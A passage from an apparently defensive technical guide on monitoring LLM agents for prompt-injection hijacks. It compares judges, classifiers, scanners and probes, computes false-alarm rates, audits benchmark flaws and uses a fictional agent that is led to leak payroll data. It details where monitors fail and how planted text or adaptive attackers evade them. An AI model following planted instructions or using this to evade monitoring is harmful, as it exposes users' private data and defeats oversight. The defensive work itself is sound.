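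1. A classifier trained on past sessions, harmless and hijacked, estimates the probability that the call is malicious. It allows the call below 0.33, blocks it from 0.66 upwards and passes anything in between to the next layer. Its 17 features include the share of arguments that appear in the user's request and the number that match text from an untrusted source.
2. An allowlist holds argument values from earlier harmless sessions, such as recipients and account numbers. It allows the call only if the values are on the list and come from a trusted source.
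3. A language model decides the remaining cases. It receives the request, the call, the origin of each argument, a few earlier calls and short excerpts from the untrusted text that supplied the arguments.

The shared channel in call 6 could be on the allowlist, because the manager often writes to the outside firm. But in this session the channel's name came from Proposal B, so the second layer would not approve it. If the first layer hadn't already blocked the call, the judge would find that the manager asked only for a post to #procurement. In the auditor session she named the channel herself, so the first layer has evidence supporting the call even though the channel is new. Simple text matching can therefore do part of the comparison with the request before any judge runs.

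The designers built a benchmark of 3,299 harmless and 2,081 hijacked sessions, covering seven agents. They also tested the system on sessions from AgentDojo and AgentDyn, with either the trained classifier or a set of structural rules as the first layer. The table shows results on sessions not used in training.

| First layer | Test sessions | Harmless sessions allowed | Hijacked sessions blocked |
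|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Designers' own benchmark | 96.4% | 96.8% |
| Rules | Designers' own benchmark | 89.3% | 95.3% |
| Classifier | AgentDojo and AgentDyn | 69.1% | 91.2% |
| Rules | AgentDojo and AgentDyn | 87.1% | 93.2% |

The paper's abstract gives higher figures for AgentDojo and AgentDyn, where the system allowed 95.1% of harmless sessions and blocked 94.3% of hijacked ones. The designers built the rules and the allowlist from the same sessions they used for this test. They justify this as a fair comparison with Progent and CaMeL, whose policies also cover the whole benchmark, but the figures are weak evidence of how the system would do on a company's future sessions.

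The classifier did badly on the older benchmarks partly because it had only 126 harmless sessions from them, and partly because the users in those benchmarks leave details out of their requests. A typical user asks the agent to pay the bill in a file without stating the recipient or amount, which the agent has to find. The designers argue that real users usually state at least one such detail, but they give no usage data.

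With carefully tuned instructions, the judge alone did about as well as the whole system on the designers' benchmark, allowing 98.0% of harmless sessions and blocking 95.4% of hijacked ones. With untuned instructions, the same model allowed 82.0% and blocked 75.5%. This is a good reason not to rely on the judge alone, because a company can't assume that instructions tuned for one set of agents will work as well for its own.

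### Vague requests and instructions in documents

A vague request is a weak baseline. "Pay the bill" could refer to any of several invoices, and Agent-Sentry treats such cases as out of scope. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns that the classifier in its coding agent may allow some risky actions when the user's intent is ambiguous. If the manager asks the agent to "deal with the suppliers", a judge could connect almost any message to that request.

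The monitor can ask the user what she meant, but people tend to approve what the agent proposes. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts probably concern safe commands, so the figure doesn't show how often users approve harmful ones. A question such as "Which channel should receive this?" may work better than a request for approval, since the user has to supply the answer.

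Some users deliberately let a document decide what the agent does. Zhu and colleagues argue that MELON's nine false alarms represent real security risks, because those users asked the agent to follow instructions that nobody had checked. They are right about the risk, but the user still doesn't get the work done. *APEX* (2026) makes a more basic objection, that such methods measure what drove an action instead of what the user authorised. When a user says "do everything on my to-do list", the list drives every action, but the user has authorised all of them.

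A judge can handle such a request better than MELON if it considers how far the user's permission reasonably extends. Permission to work through a to-do list covers booking a room, but hardly sending salaries to a stranger. The distinction is hard to test because many benchmarks contain only malicious planted instructions. *No More, No Less* (2026) introduces a benchmark for command-line agents in which useful cues and irrelevant instructions appear in the same place, so an agent fails if it either follows or ignores everything there.

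### A judge that reads the attacker's text

A judge is also a language model, so planted text that reaches it may mislead it too. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) objects to defences that check whether a document looks like an injection, because the attacker controls the document and can change how it looks. It recommends checking whether the next action follows from the user's task. The attacker can't rewrite the user's request, but can still influence a judge that reads the document alongside it.

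Chennabasappa and colleagues therefore withhold tool results from AlignmentCheck. They do give it the agent's reasoning, because this often shows what prompted an action, such as an instruction on a website to transfer money. But a hijacked agent's reasoning can also repeat the planted text or contain a false excuse for the action.

Anthropic withholds more from the classifier that replaces most approval prompts in Claude Code's auto mode. The Decoder's *claude codes new auto mode tries to balance safety and speed* reports that the classifier doesn't receive tool results. BestHub's *What Problem Does Claude Code’s Auto Mode Actually Solve?*, a secondary account, reports that it doesn't receive the agent's explanations either, only the user's messages and the tool call. Anthropic says a separate detector scans tool results for planted text before the agent reads them.

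BestHub gives error rates for the classifier that suggest this limited view can be enough. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real requests inside the company and missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic data leaks. It also missed 17% of 52 cases in which an overeager agent did something the user didn't intend. Those 52 cases are too few for a precise rate and involve no attacker, but they show an advantage over MELON, which isn't designed to raise an alarm when the agent exceeds its instructions without any planted text.

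Withholding results also prevents the judge from checking some details. If the manager asks the agent to pay an invoice, the judge can't check the account number without seeing the invoice. Agent-Sentry gives its judge a short excerpt, marked as data, and tells it to look for passages that address the agent rather than record facts. The Agent-Sentry paper acknowledges that this would not reliably catch a false account number in an otherwise convincing invoice.

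It is safer for ordinary software to search the invoice and the company's supplier records for the account number, then report to the judge only whether each contains it. Some of the attacker's text may still reach the judge inside the tool call, since the summary in call 7 could repeat a sentence from Proposal B. The judge should receive the recipient and other short arguments separately from the message text, so it can check them without reading the message.

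### The cost of judging every call

| Monitor | Extra computation | Reported delay |
|---|---|---|
| AlignmentCheck | One call to a large model for each action | 0.9 and 1.5 seconds in two published examples |
| MELON | A second run of the agent's model at each step, about doubling the cost of model calls | Small if the two runs proceed in parallel |
| Agent-Sentry, with the classifier | A judge for 3.1% of the actions it checks | 0.07 seconds per session on average |
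| Agent-Sentry's judge alone | A judge for every action with lasting effects | 2.4 seconds per session on average |

One of AlignmentCheck's two examples would have exceeded Copilot Studio's one-second limit, so by default the call would have gone ahead without a decision. Long sessions also require more processing. If the judge rereads every earlier call each time it checks a new one, it processes n(n + 1)/2 call records over a session of n calls, which is 28 for seven calls and 1,275 for fifty. AlignmentCheck limits this by cutting the history to a fixed length.

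To reduce computation, Chennabasappa and colleagues propose checking only risky actions and training a smaller model to imitate the large judge. According to BestHub, Anthropic's classifier starts with a fast filter and reasons at length only about actions the filter flags.

### Combining the two baselines

A monitor can combine a history score and a request score for each call. The point values in this example are invented. The history score is the surprise, in bits, of the call's rarest feature, such as its place in the sequence or its destination. The request score is 0 if the user clearly asked for the call, 5 if a broad request might cover it and 10 if no part of the request needs it. The monitor allows a call if the combined score is below 7, holds it for approval from 7 to 15 and blocks it above 15.

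If none of 900 earlier sessions about proposals involved opening the payroll sheet or posting to outsiders, each of those actions scores 9.8 bits. If all of 200 earlier messages about payroll went to colleagues, the first one to an outsider scores log₂ 202, or about 7.7 bits.

| Call | History | Request | Total | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call 4, search for "payroll" | 4.3 | 5 | 9.3 | Check later calls more closely, since a search sends nothing out |
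| Call 5, read the payroll sheet | 9.8 | 10 | 19.8 | Block |
| Call 6, post salaries to the shared channel | 9.8 | 10 | 19.8 | Block |
| Payroll figures to the auditor, as the manager asked | 7.7 | 0 | 7.7 | Hold for approval |
| Delivery update to the shared channel, when she asked only for a summary | 1.2 | 10 | 11.2 | Hold for approval |

Either kind of evidence alone would justify only holding call 5, but the two together justify ending the session before the salaries enter the agent's context. The auditor's post scores far lower than call 6, although both send payroll data to outsiders. The manager gets one prompt, which should show the channel and the figures. If the company prefers not to interrupt her, it can waive the history score whenever she has named both the data and the recipient.

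The result depends on where the instruction came from. Suppose she asks the agent to answer the day's messages, and in one of them someone claiming to be the auditor asks for the payroll figures. The request score is then 5 and the total is 12.7, so the monitor would still hold the call even if the company had waived the history score for recipients she names herself.

The combined score also gives some protection when one baseline fails. If planted text caused the judge to rate call 6 as serving the request, the history score of 9.8 would still be high enough to hold the call. The request score of 10 would also be enough if a contaminated baseline made posts to outsiders look normal. The company has to use its own sessions to set the points and thresholds, because a judge that often misreads requests should get less weight.

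Not every agent needs both comparisons. A scheduled agent has no user request, so its baseline must be past sessions or the written purpose of its job. A new employee's general assistant has no useful history, but a judge can compare its calls with the employee's requests from the first day. For an established agent that reads outsiders' text and can send private data, the company should compare consequential calls with both past sessions and the user's request, starting with the historical check because it takes less compute. It should also send the judge a sample of calls that look ordinary, because an attacker may want only a routine action, which wouldn't look unusual compared with past sessions.

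## How many alarms will be false, and how to test a detector

The combined monitor would hold the auditor's payroll post, although the manager had asked for it. She can clear one such false alarm with a click. The number of false alarms per real hijack depends on the detector's error rates and on how rare hijacks are, and most published tests don't account for that rarity.

### From error rates to alarms

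Precision, the share of flagged sessions that were in fact hijacked, follows from three numbers. Let π be the base rate, r the recall and f the false-positive rate. Among N sessions, πN are hijacked, and the detector flags rπN of them. The other (1 − π)N are harmless, and the detector flags f(1 − π)N of those. Dividing the true alarms by all alarms removes N:

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

Abbasi and colleagues apply this formula in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*. One of their detectors has an AUROC of 0.879 and, at its alarm threshold, a recall of 0.771 and a false-positive rate of 0.192. If 2% of sessions are hijacked, 1,000 sessions give these counts:

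| | Sessions | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacked | 20 | 15.4 | 4.6 |
| Harmless | 980 | 188.2 | 791.8 |
| Total | 1,000 | 203.6 | 796.4 |

The precision is 15.4 / 203.6, or 0.076, which means about 12 false alarms for every true one. At ten minutes per alarm, staff would spend 34 hours reviewing a fifth of all sessions, and the detector would still miss about five hijacks. The AUROC does not reflect this because it compares one hijacked session with one harmless session, whereas harmless sessions outnumber hijacked ones 49 to 1 in this traffic.

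The same arithmetic applies to detectors from the two preceding sections. The table shows their precision at two base rates, calculated from the error rates in their designers' own tests.

| Detector | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision at 2% | Precision at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zavrak's XGBoost | 92.7% | 7.1% | 21% | 1.3% |
| Agent-Sentry, with the classifier | 96.8% | 3.6% | 35% | 2.6% |
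| AlignmentCheck, on Meta's benchmark | 83% | 2.5% | 40% | 3.2% |
| DriftNet | 98.5% | 1.5% | 57% | 6.2% |
| Skynet, on ATBench | 82.7% | 0.9% | 65% | 8.4% |

At a base rate of 0.1%, even the best of these detectors would raise about 11 false alarms for every true one. The order of the rows follows the false-positive rate much more closely than recall. When hijacks are rare, halving the false-positive rate nearly doubles precision, while raising recall from 83% to 98% barely changes it.

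Abbasi and colleagues used base rates from 1% to 10%, but the lower end reflects the size of their test set, not an estimate of real traffic. The true rate could be far lower, because only successful hijacks count towards it. If 1% of sessions contained planted text and the agent followed it in 2% of those, the base rate would be 0.02%. A model that resists more of these attacks makes the company safer, but a larger share of its alarms will be false.

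### How good a detector would have to be

Solving the formula for f gives the highest false-positive rate that still achieves a chosen precision P:

f = πr(1 − P) / ((1 − π)P).

Suppose the base rate is 0.1%, the recall is 0.8 and the company wants half its alarms to be true. Then the false-positive rate f must be 0.0008 / 0.999, or about 0.0008. In 10,000 sessions, the detector would find eight of the ten hijacks and raise eight false alarms. This rate is 240 times lower than the 0.192 in the worked example.

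To be 95% confident that a detector meets this target, a company needs to test it on about 3 / 0.0008 = 3,750 harmless sessions without a single alarm, by the 3/n estimate used earlier for baselines. If one false alarm occurs, it needs about 5,900 sessions. The main test set that Abbasi and colleagues used has 825 harmless sessions, so a detector that flagged none of them could still have a false-positive rate of nearly 0.4%, more than four times the target.

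The sessions also have to be varied, because running the Monday report 3,750 times would show only that the detector raises few false alarms on that report. At a base rate of 0.1%, 3,750 sessions of real traffic would include about four hijacks, so someone has to investigate each alarm before counting it as false.

### Two benchmarks and what the detectors learned from them

Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations of detectors, including those of TraceAegis, Praetor, Skynet and DriftNet. In the test sets that mixed harmless sessions with attacks or other anomalies, abnormal sessions made up 16% to 86% of the total. None of the evaluations varied that share, and only Praetor's included attackers who adapt to the detector.

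They then ran their own experiments on two benchmarks. The first comes from Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026), in *AgentDrift*, who also used it to train DriftNet. A language model generated all 12,536 sessions, which cover email, banking, web browsing, coding and medical work. They fall into four classes:

- 4,000 ordinary sessions;
- 5,536 hijacked sessions;
- 1,500 sessions in which the agent reads planted text and refuses to follow it;
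- 1,500 harmless sessions that look suspicious, for example because a colleague asks the agent to forward a report to the company's own audit address.

The second is AgentDojo, whose sessions come from agents working in simulated services. In *AgentDojo*, Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) use a program to inspect the state of each service and decide whether the attacker reached the goal. They did not use a language model for this because planted text might hijack it too. Abbasi and colleagues took 2,294 hijacked sessions and 392 harmless ones from recorded runs by five models.

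Their trained detectors included logistic regression on simple counts, a neural network that reads the order of the calls, a rebuilt version of DriftNet's design, and a classifier that reads the full text. They set each main threshold to flag 80% of the hijacked sessions in the training data and did not adjust it during testing.

The harmless sessions in a test affect the result as much as the attacks do. The detector in the worked example flagged 11.8% of ordinary sessions and 38.7% of harmless sessions that looked suspicious. At a 2% base rate, its precision would be 0.117 if all harmless sessions were ordinary and 0.039 if they all looked suspicious. The precision of 0.076 comes from a test set in which 27% of harmless sessions looked suspicious. A finance department that regularly sends payroll data to auditors could therefore get many more false alarms than a design team using the same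 detector.

Average recall can also hide large differences between types of hijack. Pinjari and Saint-Germain tested a crude detector based on six features, such as the number of outside recipients and suspicious keywords. It found 88.0% of the hijacks in which the agent served the attacker until the end, but only 8.2% of those in which the agent followed the attacker for one or two steps and then returned to its task. The fictional session is closer to the second type because it ends with the manager's summary.

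#### New tools

Abbasi and colleagues tested the effect of unfamiliar tools by hiding the names of a growing share of tools from detectors trained on AgentDrift. They changed nothing else in the sessions, so the loss of accuracy came from tool coverage alone.

| What the detector reads | AUROC, all tools known | AUROC, no tools known | False-positive rate, all known | False-positive rate, none known |
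|---|---|---|---|---|
| General behaviour, such as the number of calls | 0.830 | 0.830 | 0.284 | 0.284 |
| Behaviour and a count for each tool | 0.879 | 0.787 | 0.192 | 0.657 |
| Behaviour and the order of calls | 0.936 | 0.674 | 0.045 | 0.737 |

The third detector goes from best to worst as the share of known tools falls from 100% to zero, and the rankings cross at around 50%. When no tools are known, it flags almost three quarters of harmless sessions, so the company would notice the many false alarms before it noticed missed hijacks.

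Most of the drop in performance came from the marker that the detectors use for unknown tools, which never appeared in their training data. When Abbasi and colleagues randomly replaced a fifth of the tool names with this marker during training, the third detector still had an AUROC of 0.794 with every tool unknown. Its false-positive rate stayed at or below 7% throughout. A company that builds its own detector can easily make this change. A similar test on AgentDojo did not consistently reproduce the change in ranking between the two simpler detectors, so the 50% figure is not a general limit.

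#### A new benchmark

The detectors trained on AgentDrift did no better than guessing on AgentDojo, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.52. The detector from the worked example flagged 22.4% of harmless sessions and 22.5% of hijacked ones. The same types of detector scored between 0.741 and 0.996 when trained on other AgentDojo tasks, so the sessions could be classified.

The text classifier scored 0.999 on AgentDrift but 0.520 after the move to AgentDojo. It may have relied on differences in wording, because the model that generated the AgentDrift sessions worded ordinary and hijacked ones differently. For instance, the number "2026" appears in 74% of ordinary training sessions but fewer than 5% of hijacked ones. A classifier can use such differences to get a nearly perfect score without learning anything about hijacking.

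AgentDojo has a similar weakness. Five fixed phrases from its attack templates appear in 99.6% of the hijacked sessions and none of the harmless ones, so searching for them gives an AUROC of 0.998. The search would also flag 94.7% of the sessions in which the attack failed. These alarms may still lead staff to a poisoned document, but a company should count them separately from detected hijacks.

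#### AlignmentCheck on the same sessions

AlignmentCheck, Meta's action monitor, did carry over to new benchmarks. Abbasi and colleagues gave its published instructions to two models that had not been trained on these benchmarks for the task. On AgentDojo, the monitor reached an AUROC of 0.930 with Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, and 0.934 with Claude Sonnet 5.5. It compares each action with the user's request, which is possible with any set of tools.

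| Judge | Benchmark | Hijacked sessions flagged | Harmless sessions flagged | Precision at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | AgentDojo | 90.0% | 17.3% | 0.096 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | AgentDrift | 84.7% | 22.1% | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | AgentDojo | 88.3% | 3.8% | 0.320 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | AgentDrift | 87.4% | 31.3% | 0.054 |

With the open model, more than nine in ten alarms would be false on both benchmarks. Claude did much better on AgentDojo, though the 95% interval for its precision is wide (0.203 to 0.591). It did worse than the open model on AgentDrift, so a stronger judge does not guarantee fewer false alarms. The monitor treats a missing answer as an alarm, so Claude's refusals to answer raised its false-positive rate on AgentDojo, which would otherwise have been 2.8%.

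These results suggest that Meta's own false-positive rate of 2.5% may not hold for other traffic. They don't measure Meta's product exactly, because Abbasi and colleagues used different judges and ran the monitor after each session had ended. Abbasi and colleagues also note that Meta may have developed the instructions with AgentDojo in mind, so even the 0.930 may be optimistic.

#### How far these results go

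The study covers one pair of benchmarks and tests transfer in only one direction. AgentDrift is synthetic and comes from a single model, and the two benchmarks differ in too many ways to tell which difference made the trained detectors fail. In the AgentDojo data, the harmless set is small and GPT-4o produced 81.3% of the hijacked sessions. The results show that transfer can fail badly, but they don't show how accurate a company should expect a detector trained on its own sessions to be.

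The study also did not test an attacker who adapts to the detector. Such an attacker can sharply lower the recall of trained detectors by changing a quantity they control, so recall measured against fixed attacks is optimistic.

### False alarms from scanners and probes

Many companies put a text scanner in front of the agent, usually a small model that looks for planted instructions in each tool result. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) measured the false alarms of fifteen such scanners. The study replayed the correct tool calls for AgentDojo's 97 tasks, with no attack and no language model involved, to produce 339 tool results that were certain to be harmless.

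| Scanner | Harmless results flagged | Tasks with at least one false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% |
| JasperLS | 78.5% | 97.9% |

PIGuard gave its highest possible score to a message confirming that the user's password had been updated. The figures in the third column are higher than those in the second because a task has about 3.5 results on average, and a false alarm on any one of them can stop the task. A company comparing a scanner with a session monitor therefore has to convert both false-alarm rates to the same unit.

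Error rates on ordinary text did not predict these results. ProtectAI v2 flagged only 1.2% of business emails and 0.5% of web pages. Liu then repeated the test on τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. Most of the scanners that raised many false alarms on AgentDojo also raised many on τ-bench, so a company can learn a good deal about a scanner by testing it on a small sample of real tool results.

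Detection rates carried over much less well. With thresholds set for a 1% false-positive rate, PIGuard caught 95.1% of attacks on the BIPIA benchmark and 2.1% on AgentDojo. Its training data included 1,116 inputs from BIPIA. Horizon-Labs caught 82.2% of attacks on AgentDojo and all of those on τ-bench. Liu found no overlap between Horizon-Labs's training data and the benchmarks, but its makers had trained it on instructions planted in tool results. All these attacks were fixed in advance, and the tool results were simulated and tidier than real web pages and files.

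A probe is another first filter that needs little compute. It reads the internal values that a model computes while processing text and estimates whether the latest tool result contains planted instructions. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, found an easy shortcut in the standard test of such probes, which takes its harmless examples from other moments in attacked sessions. Seven numbers describing the position in the conversation and the lengths of the texts were enough for an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98, without any information from inside the model.

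They built fairer comparisons by changing one thing at a time. A "clean twin" is the same moment in the same task without the planted text. A "look-alike" puts a harmless notice in the format the attack used. The table gives the median over six open models, in applications included in the probes' training data.

| Training data | Clean twins flagged | Look-alikes flagged | Second checks per million tool results |
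|---|---|---|---|
| Standard examples | 80% | 98% | 315,000 |
| With twins and look-alikes added | 17% | 11% | 74,000 |

The last column assumes that 1% of tool results contain an attack and that a slower model checks everything the probe flags. At the default threshold and one second per check, this takes about 88 hours with the standard probe and 21 with the improved one. When Kale and Vishwanath instead set the threshold so that the probe flagged 1% of a new application's normal results, the standard probe stopped 87% of successful attacks and the improved one 74%. Better training examples reduced the reliance on shortcuts, but in a new application, which probe did better still depended on the threshold.

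### Attacks that never happened

A test can also mislabel failed attacks as successful. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (Shaw, 2026) audited a benchmark that counted an attack as successful whenever the agent used a tool named in the attacker's goal. Under that rule, 21.7% of 258 attack runs counted as successful. When Shaw also checked the arguments passed to the tool, the rate was 1.2%. In the other 53 runs that the benchmark had counted as successful, the agent had used the tool for the user's own task.

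The manager's request would trigger the same error. It needs the posting tool for call 7, so a scorer that ignores the channel would count every completed session as a theft. Such labels also distort a detector's measured recall. Three of Shaw's 258 runs were real successes, but the faulty rule counted 56, so a perfect detector, which would flag only the three real ones, would appear to have a recall of 5%.

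The audited benchmark's second fault was that it failed to deliver 39 of its 43 attacks. The planted text never entered the files or messages that the agent read, but each run still counted as a trial. The small model Llama 3.1 8B had a reported attack success rate of 62.8%. In Shaw's corrected test, it read the planted text in 41 of 43 cases and never followed it. The original figure was therefore almost meaningless, though the corrected result doesn't show that the model is safe, because the test used a small, fixed set of attacks.

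Language models can also mislabel sessions. Pinjari and Saint-Germain asked the model that had generated AgentDrift to review the dataset's sessions, and it rejected 1,494 of the 1,500 harmless sessions that looked suspicious, typically because of their suspicious content. In a manual audit of 1,200 sessions from all classes, 99.6% of the labels were correct. A company can use a model to sort its test sessions, but a person should check the difficult ones.

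### A test procedure

A company can avoid most of these errors by testing in the following order.

1. **Start with local traffic.** Run the detector silently on recent sessions from the company's own agents, and have someone investigate every alarm. For hijacked sessions, use a test copy of the document store and the messaging service. Confirm from the trace that the agent read the planted text and then made a harmful call, with the harmful arguments. A session in which it resisted belongs in a separate group.

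2. **Hold out tasks and tools.** Keep some types of request and at least one connector out of the training data, and report tool coverage with every result. A random split of sessions can hide a loss of accuracy like the one Zavrak found on new tasks.

3. **Add hard harmless cases.** The auditor session is one, because it has the same steps as the theft. For each hijacked session, also run a clean twin with the same request and an unaltered Proposal B, and another in which the proposal contains a harmless instruction, such as a request to reply by Friday. Report the false-positive rate for each group, since an average depends on how many hard cases the test happens to include.

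4. **Fix the threshold before the final test.** Choose it on older sessions and leave it alone. If the monitor is supposed to prevent theft, give it only the part of the session that precedes each call, and count an alarm as a success only if it comes before call 6. Then let testers revise their attacks against the fixed detector. With 100 hijacked sessions and 80 detected, the 95% interval for recall still runs from about 71% to 87%, so small differences between detectors mean little.

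5. **Set an alarm budget.** Suppose the company runs 2,000 sessions a day and its staff can investigate ten alarms. At a base rate of 0.1% and a recall of 0.8, 1.6 of those alarms would be true, which leaves room for 8.4 false ones. The false-positive rate can then be at most 8.4 / 1,998, or about 0.4%. Only 16% of alarms would be true, but the workload is manageable. The company should repeat the calculation for several base rates, because it doesn't know the real one. A monitor that blocks calls needs a separate limit, based on how many harmless tasks users will accept losing.

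6. **Test the second check together with the first.** If two checks make independent errors and an alarm requires both, their recalls multiply and so do their false-positive rates. Suppose a second check confirms 90% of the true alarms in the worked example and 5% of the false ones. Per 1,000 sessions, about 14 true and 9 false alarms would remain, which raises the precision from 0.076 to about 0.6 and lowers the recall from 0.771 to 0.69. The real gain may be smaller, because a session like the auditor's can mislead both checks. The company therefore has to measure the second check on sessions that the first one flagged.

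7. **Retest after every update.** A new model, connector or detector version can change the error rates, so the company should rerun the saved tests and add a fresh sample of harmless traffic. Moving the threshold until the number of alarms returns to normal is not enough. When Abbasi and colleagues did this for detectors facing a new area of work with new tools, the network that reads the order of calls found only 12% to 27% of the hijacked sessions. The company needs new hijacked test sessions as well, because a normal number of alarms gives no information about the hijacks that the detector now misses.
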